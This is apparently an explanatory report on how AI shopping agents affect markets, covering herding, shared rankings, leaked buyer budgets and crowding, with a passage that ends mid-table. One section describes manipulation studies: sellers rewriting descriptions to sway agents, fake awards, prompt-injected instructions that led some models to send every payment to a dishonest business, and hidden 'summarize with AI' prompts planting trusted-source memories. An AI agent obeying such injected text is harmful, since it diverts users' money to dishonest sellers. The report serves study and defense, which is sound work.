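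The shoppers in the model make a common mistake. They pay too much attention to whichever differs more in proportion, price or quality. Accurate advice can therefore lead some of them to a worse choice than they made before. In this example with invented numbers, a shopper for whom price stands out counts only 60% of what each product is worth to them:

| Quality | Real value to the shopper | Price without AI | Price with the assistant |
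|---|---|---|---|
| High | $500 | $230 | $210 |
| Middle | $400 | Not on the platform | $140 |
| Low | $200 | $60 | $50 |

Without AI, the shopper compares high with low. High seems to offer a surplus of $70 (60% of $500, minus $230) and low seems to offer $60, so they buy high and get a real surplus of $270. With AI, the assistant correctly lists high and middle as the two best products. High now seems to offer $90 and middle $100, so the shopper buys middle. Their real surplus is $260, which is $10 less than before, even though the best product is on the list and costs $20 less. Guo and colleagues find that such losses can occur while shoppers as a group gain.

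Delegation would avoid this mistake, since the agent would buy the high-quality product and leave the shopper with $290. But shoppers' excessive attention to price also helps keep prices down. In the model without AI, shoppers who count only 60% of a product's value buy the same products as shoppers who count all of it, but pay 60% of the price. An agent that judges quality correctly removes this downward pressure on prices. Prices can then rise if the platform already sells the high- and middle-quality products, because the low-quality product that the agent adds may not compete strongly enough to keep them down.

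Assistance can raise prices on the same platform for another reason. The maker of the middle-quality product could cut its price to win customers from the low-quality one, but its existing customers would then pay less too. It may instead keep its price high and leave the customers who want something cheaper to the low-quality product. On a platform that sells the high- and low-quality products, assistance lowers both prices, because the middle one is a closer rival to each. The model assumes that the AI knows exactly how much each shopper values quality and that products cost nothing to make, so it is more useful for explaining why prices might move than for predicting how much.

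### Complicated fees

An agent that makes fewer mistakes can still leave its users paying more if sellers profit from the mistakes that remain. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (Ning, 2026) tested this with AI buyers and two simulated sellers of subscriptions. Each seller chose how much to add to its monthly price and whether to describe its fees simply or in a way that required more calculation. A plan might have a $30 setup charge, a $20 monthly fee, a $2 charge for each unit over ten used in a month, and a $3 credit for each month in which the customer uses at least 12 units. Someone who uses 14 units a month would pay $330 over a year.

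One group of AI buyers had a calculator, and another received the correct total for every plan. The buyers with the calculator chose the best offer 84% of the time, compared with 69% for those with the totals. Buyers with the totals could still make mistakes when weighing cost against value. If sellers had picked their prices and descriptions at random, buyers would have done better with the calculator than with the totals.

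But sellers choose the prices and descriptions that earn them the most. Ning calculated which combinations would leave neither seller with a reason to change. In the worst of these for buyers, their surplus was 53 units with the totals and 33 with the calculator. A seller's incentive to complicate its fees depends on which mistakes an agent makes as well as how many. Ten mistakes that each cost the user $1 give the seller less reason to do so than two mistakes that each earn it an extra $50.

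The result is uncertain and comes from 48 invented scenarios. When Ning resampled the scenarios and recalculated the sellers' choices, the difference ranged from 13 units in favor of the calculator to 34 units in favor of the totals. The result is a good reason to test agents against sellers who respond to them, but not a good reason to take calculators away.

### What a conversation reveals about the buyer

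A seller can also charge more if the agent reveals how much its user would pay. *When Agents Shop for You* (Alavi and Nozari, April 2026) reports an experiment in which AI agents shopped for headphones by talking to an AI seller. Some agents received a description of their user, such as a graduate student who needed headphones for the library or an audiophile with an expensive stereo. The researchers had assigned each description a maximum price, from $50 to $500, but didn't tell the agent what it was. Other agents received the maximum as a number, with strict instructions to keep it secret.

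A separate AI model then read each conversation and estimated the most the buyer would pay. For agents with a description, its estimates rose by an average of $100 for every $100 increase in the true maximum. It estimated $88 for the student, whose true maximum was $50, and $510 for the audiophile, whose true maximum was $500. For agents with a secret number, the estimates rose by only $21 for every $100 increase.

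Removing every mention of jobs, hobbies and possessions from the conversations hardly helped, as the estimates still rose by $93. The way the agents shopped still revealed what their users were like. The student's agent asked whether a better pair was worth another $40, while the audiophile's asked about technical details and didn't object to a $400 price. An agent that represents its user well will tend to ask such questions, so telling it to be discreet is unlikely to solve the problem.

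The experiment doesn't show that anyone paid more. The seller had a fixed price list and could offer at most a 10% discount. The researchers guessed the maximum price for each kind of person, and the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, played the buyer, the seller and the estimator. A real seller using a different model with real customers might find the conversations harder to interpret.

A seller that could learn what shoppers are willing to pay from their agent's questions would gain most where it has few rivals and can charge each customer a different price. Suppose a vacuum cleaner costs $100 to make, and two shoppers value it at $180 and $250. If the seller must charge both the same price, it earns the most at $180, and the second shopper keeps a surplus of $70. If the agent's questions reveal the $250 valuation, the seller can ask that shopper for nearly $250. A rival selling a similar machine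 for $190 would prevent this, provided that the agent checks other sellers.

Leaking what buyers would pay to the seller may do less harm if the agent already uses a rule designed to keep prices low. In Ichihashi and Smolin's model, giving the seller this information for each buyer changes neither the average price nor buyers' total surplus, as long as the agent adjusts its rule to what the seller knows. Prices vary more from buyer to buyer, and buyers share the gains more evenly, but those who value the product highly can pay more.

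Alavi and Nozari suggest sending requests through an intermediary that hides whom it is acting for. An agent with many users could do this by asking every seller the same questions for all of them and comparing the answers privately. The seller would then learn little about any one buyer, but it couldn't tailor its suggestions to them. Giving the agent a secret budget instead of a description also reveals less to the seller, but Zhu and colleagues found that a large budget can make the agent bargain less hard.

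## What happens when an agent sends everyone to the same products?

If an AI agent sends all its users to the same vacuum cleaner, they may lose nothing as long as it's a good one and the factory can keep making it. They can lose when the product is scarce, or when so few people try the alternatives that a better one goes unnoticed. The problem for sellers is that a change in the agent can move thousands of orders at once.

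### Copying other buyers and sharing a rule

Herding means that buyers copy earlier buyers. Suppose shoppers choose between vacuum cleaners A and B one at a time. Each has a friend whose advice is right two times out of three, and each can see what earlier shoppers bought. If the first two buy A, the third should buy A even if their own friend recommends B, because two friends outweigh one. Everyone after that is in the same position, so they all buy A regardless of what their own friends recommend. If shoppers follow their own friend whenever the evidence is balanced, the crowd settles on the worse vacuum cleaner one time in five.

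Correlated choices can arise without copying, as when the simulated agents all chose one freight carrier on the first day, but they can start a herd, in which later buyers copy earlier ones. If one agent sends 10,000 shoppers to product A, the store may label A a bestseller, and later shoppers may treat those sales as 10,000 separate opinions in its favor, when they are closer to one opinion, the agent's. Reviews add new information because people write them after using the product, so a bad vacuum cleaner should eventually get bad reviews. But shoppers can't learn from A's reviews that product B is better.

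Agents respond to the number of reviews too. Suppose two products start with equally many, but one sells 10% more for some other reason, such as its brand. If reviews build up in proportion to sales and everyone uses the same agent, the formula that Allouah and colleagues fitted to their agents' choices implies that

long-run sales ratio = starting sales ratio ^ (1 ÷ (1 − c))

where c measures how strongly the agent responds to the number of reviews. It was about 0.42 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.74 for GPT-4.1, so the 10% lead would grow to 18% with the first and 44% with the second. A lead would keep growing without limit only if doubling a product's reviews at least doubled its sales relative to its rival's, and none of the agents they tested reacted that strongly.

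### When a more accurate agent leaves its users worse off

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that advice can be more accurate for each person who uses it and still lead to worse results when everyone uses it. In their model, two employers each hire one candidate from the same pool. Each employer can rank the candidates itself or use an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both employers the same ranking. They hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate left on its list.

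Here is a version for shoppers, with invented numbers. Three secondhand watches are worth $100, $20 and $0 more than their prices, and two shoppers each want one. A ranking is either correct, or it overlooks the best watch and puts it last. A shopper who searches alone overlooks it 40% of the time, independently of the other shopper. The agent overlooks it only 20% of the time, but both of its users get the same list. The table shows one shopper's average surplus:

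| | Other shopper searches alone | Other shopper uses the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Searches alone | $52 | $48 |
| Uses the agent | $64 | $50 |

Each shopper does better using the agent, whatever the other does. But if both use it, each gets $50, compared with $52 if both search alone. The best watch goes unsold 20% of the time when both use the agent, but only 16% of the time when both search alone, because then it goes unsold only if both overlook it. An agent that overlooked it less than 16% of the time would leave both better off.

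The shoppers would do best if the agent ranked the watches separately for each of them and made independent mistakes. Each would then get $58, and neither would be worse off. But copies of a model often make the same mistakes, so the second ranking might have to come from a different model, which could be less accurate.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's result depends on two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about the best option, the first choice on either list must be better on average than the second choice on the same list. Second, the person who chooses second must do better when the first person used a less accurate method. Some kinds of error break these conditions. If each option's chance of being picked depends on its true value through the same kind of formula that Allouah and colleagues used, sharing a ranking does no harm. This is only partly reassuring, because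 the agents' scores in Allouah and colleagues' study also depended on a product's position on the page.

The losses may be small. In one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples, with three employers and four candidates, the average result fell from 0.552 to 0.551 on a scale from 0 to 1. In another, the total fell by about 4%. In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved a limit on the loss for any number of employers and sources of advice. Employers who each choose their own source get at least half of what the best combination of sources would give them, provided that no candidate has negative value and every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. If the sources are badly biased, there is no such limit.

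The model fits some kinds of shopping much better than others. Only one employer can hire a given candidate, and only one buyer can get a particular secondhand watch, hotel room or concert seat. But a factory can make another vacuum cleaner, so two people who want the best one can both have it. The model also assumes that everyone agrees on which option is best and that prices don't change. Shoppers with different tastes compete less for the same item, and a seller with one popular watch would probably raise its price.

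### What later buyers no longer learn

Even when a product can't run out, buyers depend on each other for information about it. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models buyers who arrive one after another, each looking for a firm that meets a need, such as a caterer for a party. They can check some requirements before buying, at a cost, and find out about the rest afterwards. A platform collects the results and shows them to later buyers, who check the most promising firms first. If a firm's record gets bad enough, nobody checks that firm again, so its record never improves.

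An agent that makes firms easier to check helps both its user and later buyers. Buyers are willing to give a firm more chances when each check takes little effort, so fewer good firms disappear after an unlucky start.

An agent can also check more before buying, for example by asking a caterer about a guest's allergy or whether a particular date is free. This helps the current buyer, but its effect on later buyers depends on what the platform records. Suppose a caterer's menu is equally likely to suit 80% or 40% of buyers, and the caterer is free on the right date half of the time. If buyers check only the menu, one failed check cuts the chance that the menu suits 80% of buyers from 50% to 25%. If an agent checks both the menu and the date, and the platform records only that the caterer failed, the chance falls only to 43%, because the date may have been the problem.

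Later buyers now learn less about the menu from each failure. Without the agent, a buyer would have discovered the wrong date after booking, and the platform would have recorded it separately. The 80% caterer also fails 60% of checks instead of 20%, so a long run of failures is more likely. Lucier and colleagues prove that such a change can make buyers abandon more good firms and can leave later buyers worse off.

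They also simulated a market with 15 firms and 5,000 buyers whose agents could check all five requirements before buying. An average of 13.3 firms were still in use at the end when the platform recorded the result of each check, compared with 6.7 when it recorded only whether a firm had passed. Buyers' average gain was also lower in the second case, at 0.76 instead of 0.92. Under both kinds of record, buyers in the simulation still did better with deeper checks than with shallower ones, because the better matches made up for the lost firms. They might not do so for a buyer whose unusual needs only a lost firm could meet.

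Deeper checks can hurt buyers if firms can change their prices, even when the platform records everything and no firm disappears. Fewer firms pass a deeper check, so those that do have fewer rivals and can charge more.

Recording the reason for each rejection would burden buyers little, apart from some loss of privacy. Lucier and colleagues note that counts of passes and failures are enough in their model, so the platform doesn't have to publish conversations. The operator of a shared agent is well placed to keep these counts because it can see why its agent rejected a product for each user, while a store may see only that nobody ordered the product.

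Asking users more questions makes purchases more varied when users' needs differ. The questions take time, so they might be worth asking for an $800 TV but not for a $20 kettle. The operator still has to record which answer ruled a product out, or the extra questions will add to the unexplained failures.

### Products that have no reviews yet

A new product starts with few reviews, and it may never sell enough to get more if agents favor widely reviewed products. The coefficients from Allouah and colleagues' mock store imply that a product with 10 reviews would sell about one-seventh as often as an otherwise identical product with 1,000 if Claude Sonnet 4 did the shopping, and about one-thirtieth as often if GPT-4.1 did. The true gap may be different, because these estimates come from extrapolating the fitted formula a long way.

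People who shop for themselves may try a new product for reasons such as a taste for novelty, their usual brand being sold out, or a friend working for the manufacturer. Some of them write the product's first reviews. When an agent always buys the product with the best record, most of these purchases no longer happen.

An agent could explore deliberately by sometimes recommending a product to find out how good it is. Suppose the usual vacuum cleaner gives each of 10,000 users a surplus of $50. A new one has a 20% chance of giving $70 and an 80% chance of giving $40, or $46 on average. A user who tries it loses $4 on average, so an agent that considered one user at a time would never recommend it. If 20 users tried it, they would lose $80 in total on average, but if it turned out to be better, the agent could recommend it to the other 9,980, who would gain $20 each. With a 20% chance of that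 happening, the expected net gain is about $40,000.

Twenty people risk a bad purchase, while others get nearly all the benefit. The manufacturer could solve this with a $5 discount for early buyers. Lucier and colleagues cite earlier research on such payments, and on platforms that encourage exploration by controlling what buyers know. Withholding information seems harder to justify for an agent that is supposed to work for the buyer. Exploration also does more harm when the user can't undo a bad choice, as with a wedding dinner, than when they can return the product, as with a vacuum cleaner.

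### Demand that changes overnight

When shoppers decide separately, their changes of mind mostly cancel out. If 10,000 people buy a vacuum cleaner each month and each has a 30% chance of choosing a certain brand, the brand can expect between about 2,900 and 3,100 orders in 95% of months. But if they all use one agent, and a new model cuts the brand's share by 25 percentage points, orders fall from about 3,000 to 500. One watch lost about that much share in Allouah and colleagues' store when Google updated Gemini.

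A manufacturer that expects such changes has to keep spare stock and capacity, and buyers may pay for it. A company with one product is more exposed than one with twenty. Sudden popularity can also be a problem, since a small manufacturer used to 500 orders may not be able to fill 3,000. Reusens and colleagues list the risks of many agents updating at once as an open question.

An operator could stagger an update, for example by moving a tenth of its users to the new model each week. The manufacturer would then lose 250 orders a month with each step and have time to react. But if the new model's choices are worth $1 more per order, users still on the old model lose $1 each time they buy something. Waiting could cost them far more if the update fixes a fault that dishonest sellers are exploiting, so operators shouldn't stagger security fixes to keep sales steady. An operator may also be unable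 to stagger an update if the company that supplies the model withdraws the old version.

Varying the agent's choice among products that are nearly as good as the best would also steady demand. Suppose four vacuum cleaners give a user a surplus of $50, $49, $49 and $48. An agent that always buys the best sends every order to the first, then moves all of them to another product if an update to the agent lowers its estimate for the first by $2. An agent that picks among the four at random costs its users $1 on average and never more than $2, and each manufacturer gets about a quarter of the orders before and after the update. Reusens and colleagues mention that raising a model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is, can produce more varied responses. This method is cruder because it can also make the agent more likely to pick a bad product.

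### Competing for the same tables

Restaurant tables are scarce, and agents have begun to compete for them. In *AI Is Quickly Driving Restaurant Managers Bonkers, On Multiple Fronts*, Barmann (2026) describes trying to book at a San Francisco restaurant the moment it released its reservations. A month of tables disappeared in about 90 seconds, and Barmann suspects that people couldn't have booked them that fast alone. In *Wait, Are Any of These AI Restaurant Reservation Apps Even Legal?*, Jackson (2026) mentions an entrepreneur whose agent looked for a table at one New York steakhouse hundreds of times an hour, until the booking service Resy banned him. Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reports that British restaurants are also having trouble with automated requests, around the time of Muse's launch there.

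These reports are weak evidence that agents send people to the same places. Nobody counted how many of the bookings came from agents, simple bots were booking tables long before this, and the restaurants were already popular. Barmann quotes a more specific complaint from the co-owner of the New York restaurant Golden Steer, who says AI bookings are the most likely to be cancelled. If that is true elsewhere, some tables that look booked will end up empty.

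*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) compares agents and people more clearly. In each round of the experiment, 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini chose between two identical roads, each of which got slower as more of them used it. An even split would have given everyone a 60-minute trip. When the researchers told the agents which road had been less crowded the day before, trips averaged 64 minutes. When they added a warning that other drivers would probably see the same tip and switch, the average rose to 95 minutes.

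About 96% of the agents were now on the same road, apparently to avoid a crowd that never formed on the other. Any of them could have saved about 69 minutes by switching alone. They all reasoned the same way, but they weren't herding, since each was trying to do the opposite of what it expected the others to do. Groups of 20 people who got the same tip and warning stayed close to an even split.

In mixed groups of 15 agents and five people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44, because the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. Someone who books a restaurant without an agent might benefit in the same way if the agents all crowd into another one, although real diners care which restaurant they go to, while the two roads were identical. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Haiku and Gemini also became less likely to follow the tip after the warning,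 but they didn't get stuck on one road. Ezaki and colleagues found a weaker effect in the GPT model when they turned on its reasoning mode.

Richer reasoning alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that language models competing for limited capacity coordinated no better than people or simple programs.

Having each agent flip a coin would have worked very well on the roads, with trips averaging 60.8 minutes. Giving agents different information also helped. In groups of 20 agents that otherwise saw only the previous day's travel times, trips averaged 71 minutes when no agents got the warning, 65 when five did and 95 when all did.

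Independent random choices don't always produce the right split in a small group. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), private random numbers assigned an average of 1.75 agents per group to the second of two resources, while a coordinated plan would have sent two or three every time. An operator that handles all the requests could make such a plan, for example by suggesting different restaurants of similar quality to different users. Users who just want a good dinner nearby would lose little. If many users want the same restaurant, the operator can't satisfy them all by varying its suggestions and has to decide who gets a table.

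## Is one shared agent easier to manipulate than many separate shoppers?

A shared AI agent is a more profitable target than separate shoppers because a seller that learns how to influence it can use the same trick on all its users, though each user is not necessarily easier to fool. In tests, some models ignored almost every false claim and hidden instruction, while others often sent every payment to a dishonest seller. The risk to a shared agent's users therefore depends heavily on which model it runs on and how quickly its operator fixes faults.

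### What one trick is worth

Suppose a vacuum cleaner manufacturer spends $50,000 to learn how to influence an agent. This moves 3% of the agent's purchases to the manufacturer's machine, and the manufacturer earns $5 per sale. If the agent handles a million purchases a year, the manufacturer gains 30,000 sales and earns $150,000, three times what it spent.

Now suppose that ten different agents handle 100,000 purchases each, and each needs its own trick. Influencing one of them brings in 3,000 sales and $15,000, so the manufacturer would lose $35,000 on every agent it attacked. In general, an attack pays if

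purchases × share moved × earnings per sale > cost of the attack

With these numbers, an agent is worth attacking once it handles more than about 333,000 purchases a year.

Splitting shoppers among ten agents doesn't protect them if one trick works on all ten. The manufacturer would then pay $50,000 once and earn $150,000, as before. This could easily happen, since rival operators can use the same underlying model, and different models often make the same mistakes.

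Splitting shoppers among many agents also does little to protect them when tricks are cheap. If learning to influence an agent costs only $500, the manufacturer makes $14,500 on each of the ten small agents and has a reason to attack them all. Having many agents therefore protects shoppers mainly from attacks that are expensive to develop or that risk a large fine.

People who shop for themselves also share some weaknesses. They read the same product pages, so one fake review can mislead thousands of them. But they may react less strongly than agents do, as they did to ratings in the comparison described earlier. A seller that can fake its ratings has a lot to gain from agents like those tested in the mock store that Allouah and colleagues built. There, a 0.1-star increase in a seller's rating would have let it charge about 67% more with GPT-4.1, about a third more with Claude Sonnet 4, and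 about a quarter more with Gemini 2.5 Flash, without losing any of its share of the agent's purchases.

### Rewriting a product description

Sellers can sometimes gain a lot without lying. Allouah and colleagues recorded what each of their three agents bought over 200 runs, then picked a product that had sold at least once. They showed a second AI model the page, the product's features and every competitor's share of sales, and asked it to rewrite the product's description to appeal to the agent without inventing features or adding irrelevant keywords. Then they repeated the 200 runs with the new description and the same arrangements of products.

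| Agent | Average gain in share | Categories with a significant gain |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.7 points | Toilet paper (+15.4), iPhone case (+9.0) |
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6 points | Mouse pad (+21.8), office lamp (+16.3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.8 points | iPhone case (+23.6), toothpaste (+9.0) |

The new description made a statistically significant difference in only six of the 24 combinations of agent and category. Those six account for about 90% of the total gain. A typical seller would have gained little or nothing from one rewrite, but a lucky one could have taken a fifth of the market.

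The 3% in the attack example is close to the smallest of these average gains. But the cost would be far below $50,000, because the seller only needs to rewrite a description and test it with a few hundred simulated purchases. A seller could afford to do this for many agents, including small ones, and to try again when a version fails.

It's debatable whether this is manipulation. A clearer description can help an agent find the right product, and sellers have long paid people to write good ones. But the mouse pad's share rose by 22 points while its features and price stayed the same, so GPT-4.1's choice depended heavily on the wording. Only one seller changed its text in each test. If all eight did, much of the gain would presumably cancel out, since their shares can't total more than 100%.

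### False claims and hidden instructions

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, tested dishonest methods in a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. Separate AI agents acted for the customers and for the businesses, which were Mexican restaurants or building contractors. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent searched for suitable businesses, exchanged messages with them, received offers and paid for one. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with live music and outdoor seating, and the purchase was worth something to the customer only if it met every requirement.

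In the manipulation tests, a business added dishonest text to its own description, such as fake awards, invented customer praise, frightening claims about competitors, or sentences disguised as instructions to the agent. The last method, called prompt injection, can work because a language model receives its instructions and the pages it reads as the same kind of text and may confuse the two.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all the manipulation attempts. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them, although the most aggressive injected instructions raised Gemini's payments to the dishonest restaurant to an average of 1.6 out of 3. GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B did much worse, and injected instructions often led them to send every payment to the dishonest business. Fake awards and false claims of popularity also swayed GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B.

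The weaker results don't all come from old models. GPT-OSS-20B came out after GPT-4.1, but it's small and cheap to run. An operator that handles millions of purchases could save a lot of money by using such a model, and its users might not know which model it was using.

A business could also win orders just by answering quickly. Every model that Bansal and colleagues tested chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time. The models rarely chose the third offer, so the fastest business usually had a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the best at resisting dishonest text, took the first offer every time in some of the tests. GPT-4.1 favored the first offer least, but when hiring contractors it still chose the first 60% of the time and the third 13%.

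This preference may explain why longer lists of search results made the agents' purchases worse. When the agents saw 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the agents contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted an early offer from one of them. If so, a market crowded with fast, unsuitable sellers could harm an agent's users even if no seller lies.

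### When a store and its sellers both learn

Sellers can exploit an agent's weaknesses without understanding them. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates an online store and six sellers that all learn by trial and error what earns them the most. The store decides how much its ranking depends on quality and how much on payments from sellers, and it can give one product a badge. Each seller decides how much to pay for a better position and how heavily to tailor its description to the agent. The store and the sellers never communicate, and they learn by the same method as the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues.

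The agent in the simulation is a fixed formula rather than a language model:

score = 0.15 × quality − 0.30 × price + bonuses

The first product in the ranking gets a bonus of 1.30, and the next two get 0.90. A badge adds 1.20, and a heavily tailored description can add up to 1.50. The agent is more likely to buy products with higher scores. The buyer's surplus is the quality of the product minus its price, and the outcome depends on who is learning:

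| Who learns | Average surplus | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody, and the store ranks by quality | 0.303 | |
| Only the sellers | 0.333 | +9.6% |
| Only the store | 0.222 | −27.0% |
| The store and the sellers | 0.191 | −37.1% |

Buyers gain when only the sellers learn, because the sellers of better products earn more per sale and can spend more on their descriptions. The store still ranks by quality, so the extra effort mostly promotes good products. When the store learns too, sellers of poor products can buy the top positions, and the worst product's share of sales rises from 5.5% to 18.6%.

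If the two separate effects added up, buyers would lose 17.4%. They lose more than twice that, which Affonso attributes to the store and the sellers making each other's methods more effective. But the 27.0% loss is hard to interpret, because in that case the sellers pay nothing for their positions, and such payments are the store's only income in the simulation. By Affonso's formulas, every ranking therefore earns the store nothing, so the store has no reason to learn one ranking over another, and the loss may come from arbitrary rankings.

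The results also depend on the size of the biases. Cutting all the biases by 75% reduces the loss from 37.1% to 10.9%, and removing them reduces it to about zero. Position bias alone produces a loss of 29.4%.

Removing the agent's biases would leave buyers in this simulation worse off. The scores of the best and worst products differ by only about 0.05 before the bonuses, so an agent without biases would choose almost at random. Based on Affonso's numbers, its users would get a surplus of about 0.14, less than the 0.191 they get from the biased agent even when everyone is exploiting it. The loss from manipulation would fall to zero only because a nearly random choice is hard to make worse. An agent that could judge quality for itself would protect buyers in this market. If it always bought the product with the largest surplus, they would get 0.41, however the store ranked the products.

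Real agents seem to do this better than the simulated one. For Claude Sonnet 4 in the mock store, a rating 0.25 stars higher made up for being in the bottom row instead of the top. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, less than 0.1 stars was enough. Ratings are an imperfect measure of quality, and sellers can fake them, but position did not outweigh everything else, the way it does in Affonso's formula.

The loss from joint learning is smaller when the store also earns commissions. In the simulation, it falls from 37.1% to 14.3% when the store takes 10% of each transaction as well as selling positions, and to 10.0% when it takes 20%. Affonso writes that real platforms typically take 10% to 30%. The main result of 37.1% is therefore probably too high for a store that earns most of its income from commissions.

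Affonso keeps the agent fixed for the whole simulation, while a real operator could update it. Sellers' prices are also fixed, so a seller that buys the top position can't raise its price, and one that loses it can't win buyers back with a discount. An operator would have to update the agent quickly. On average, the store and sellers needed fewer than 3,500 purchases to produce most of the extra loss from learning together, and an agent with a million purchases a month would reach that number in about three hours. If the operator blocked only the trick that the store and sellers had found, they might soon find another.

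Users can partly protect themselves by making their own choices. If they ignore the agent half the time and pick the highest-quality product themselves, the loss falls to 15.1%. But users who can reliably identify the best product have less need for an agent.

### The websites that agents read

A seller can also try to influence an agent through websites other than the store. The full French text of the Autorité de la concurrence's opinion on AI agents, *Avis n° 26-A-05* (2026), includes an experiment on which sites agents consult. In May 2026, the authority asked ChatGPT and Gemini 350 questions from people who wanted to buy something, such as a laptop, washing machine, train ticket or hotel room. It followed 200 of the questions with a request for specific offers and prices.

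ChatGPT consulted the discussion site Reddit for 306 of the 350 first questions, or 87.4%, but cited it only twice. For the follow-up questions, Gemini consulted the price comparison site Idealo 174 times out of 200, or 87%. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 171 of the follow-ups. (The authority gives this as 48.9%, which appears to divide by the 350 first questions. Out of 200, it would be 85.5%.)

A false claim on Reddit or Idealo could reach a large share of an agent's users. Reddit consists of millions of discussions by different people, so a seller would have to get its claim into the ones the agent reads. Idealo is a single service, so one wrong price there could affect every agent that relies on it. If the agent doesn't name the site it used, the user can't check whether the information there was reliable.

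The two agents relied on different sites. Reddit was not among Gemini's ten most-consulted sites for either kind of question, so a campaign there would probably affect ChatGPT's users much more. The number of sites ChatGPT cited also varied with the type of purchase. It cited 42 different sites over 100 questions about transport, but 152 over 50 questions about hotels. A dishonest hotel would probably find it harder to influence most of the sources than a dishonest travel agency would.

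The experiment doesn't show that any site changed what an agent recommended, since an agent might read a Reddit discussion and ignore it. Across all questions, the ten most-consulted sites made up only 24% of ChatGPT's consultations and about 20% of Gemini's. The authority warns that its results have no statistical significance, and that the apps people use may behave differently from the developer versions it tested. To measure the risk directly, researchers would need to change what a site says about a product and see whether the agents' recommendations change.

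### Attempts to influence real assistants

Companies have already tried to bias the recommendations of AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) found that some hid instructions behind buttons on their websites that offer to summarize a page with AI. Clicking the button also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. Free tools make the method easy to use.

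This attack targets each user's stored preferences rather than the model, so the company has to get each person to click. But it can use the same text for everyone, and one click could affect advice long afterwards. The user may not know why the assistant keeps suggesting that company. Microsoft's count of companies that tried this doesn't measure how many recommendations they changed.

Scammers can also benefit without targeting any particular agent. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store*, published around Black Friday 2026, reports that AI assistants were accidentally sending shoppers to fake stores scammers had built with AI. These shoppers may lose their whole payment and give a criminal their card details, which is worse than buying the wrong product.

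### How newer models perform

Newer models make fewer simple mistakes. In Allouah and colleagues' tests with a known right answer, GPT-4o failed to choose the highest-rated listing in 71.7% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 missed a 1% discount in more than 63%. GPT-4.1 did much better on both tests. Sellers have fewer mistakes to exploit when a model compares products more reliably, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's preference for the first offer shows that a model can resist one kind of influence and still be swayed by another.

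The fake-deal test that Manic reported in November 2026 suggests that many current models are still easy to fool. Claude Opus never bought the fake deal, but the other eight models bought it about 42% of the time on average, assuming an equal number of runs per model.

If shoppers were spread evenly over the nine models, 37% would buy the fake deal. If they all used an agent based on Claude Opus, none would, but if they all used one of the weaker models, the figure could be well above 37%. A shared agent can therefore be much safer than a mixture if people choose a good one. Most people can't run thousands of tests to find one, so published results for each agent would help. A model that passes this test might still fail against a more convincing fake.

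### What one operator can do for everyone

An operator that sees millions of purchases can notice an attack that no single shopper would. Suppose a vacuum cleaner normally gets 10% of an agent's orders, and a trick in its product description raises this to 13%. With 100 orders a day, the operator would expect about 10 for that model, so 13 would be unremarkable. With 10,000 orders a day, it would expect about 1,000, give or take 60, so 1,300 would stand out on the first day. The operator could then check whether the seller had cut the price or received better reviews. If not, it could rerun some of the requests with the old description to see whether the agent still chose the product.

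Fixing a shared agent once also protects all its users. In the example with a million purchases a year, the manufacturer needs four months to earn back its $50,000. If the operator fixes the fault after one month, the manufacturer has earned only $12,500 and loses money on the attack. But if a million separate shoppers believe a misleading advertisement, somebody has to convince each of them that it is wrong.

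Defenses also have economies of scale. A security team that costs $200,000 a year adds 20 cents to each purchase if the agent handles a million purchases a year, but $2 if it handles 100,000. Ten small agents would each be less attractive to attack than one large agent, but each might have weaker protection. A small operator could reduce this disadvantage by buying its defenses from a specialist, although operators that use the same defenses would share any faults in them.

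Some of the weaknesses have fairly simple remedies. The operator can make the agent wait until a deadline before looking at any offers, so the fastest seller has no advantage. It can show the model the same list several times in different orders and buy the product the model chooses most often, which should work better than telling the model to ignore position. It can also take prices and features from standard data fields and keep sellers' own text away from the part of the system that makes payments. The operator could also require the user's approval before the agent buys from a store it has never used. These checks take time and computing power, so they make more sense for an $800 TV than for a $5 tube of toothpaste.

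Other kinds of influence are harder to stop. A truthful description that happens to suit the model contains nothing false to detect. An operator that removed all descriptions would lose useful information, such as whether a vacuum cleaner works on thick carpets. The operator could have a different model check each choice, but this helps only when the two models make different mistakes.

Separate shoppers also lose money to fake reviews and false advertising, and an agent can take precautions that few of them would bother with, such as comparing a store's address with a list of known scams before every payment. But a scam that fools one person usually affects only that person's purchases, while a fault in a shared agent can affect many users before the operator notices. The operator therefore needs to be able to suspend purchases from a suspicious seller immediately and investigate afterwards.

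## Who keeps the gains, the buyers or the agent's operator?

Buyers keep most of a negotiated discount if they can tell when an AI agent serves them badly and can easily switch to another. If they can't, the operator can keep much of the discount through commissions, advertising or sales of its own products. The closest precedent is the American companies that negotiate drug prices for health plans. Regulators accused these companies of profiting from higher prices.

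### Where a $30 discount can go

Suppose an operator persuades a manufacturer to accept $170 instead of $200 for each vacuum cleaner that its users buy. Pass-through is the share of that $30 that reaches the user. The manufacturer gets $170 in every row of this table:

| What the operator does | User pays | Operator gets | Pass-through |
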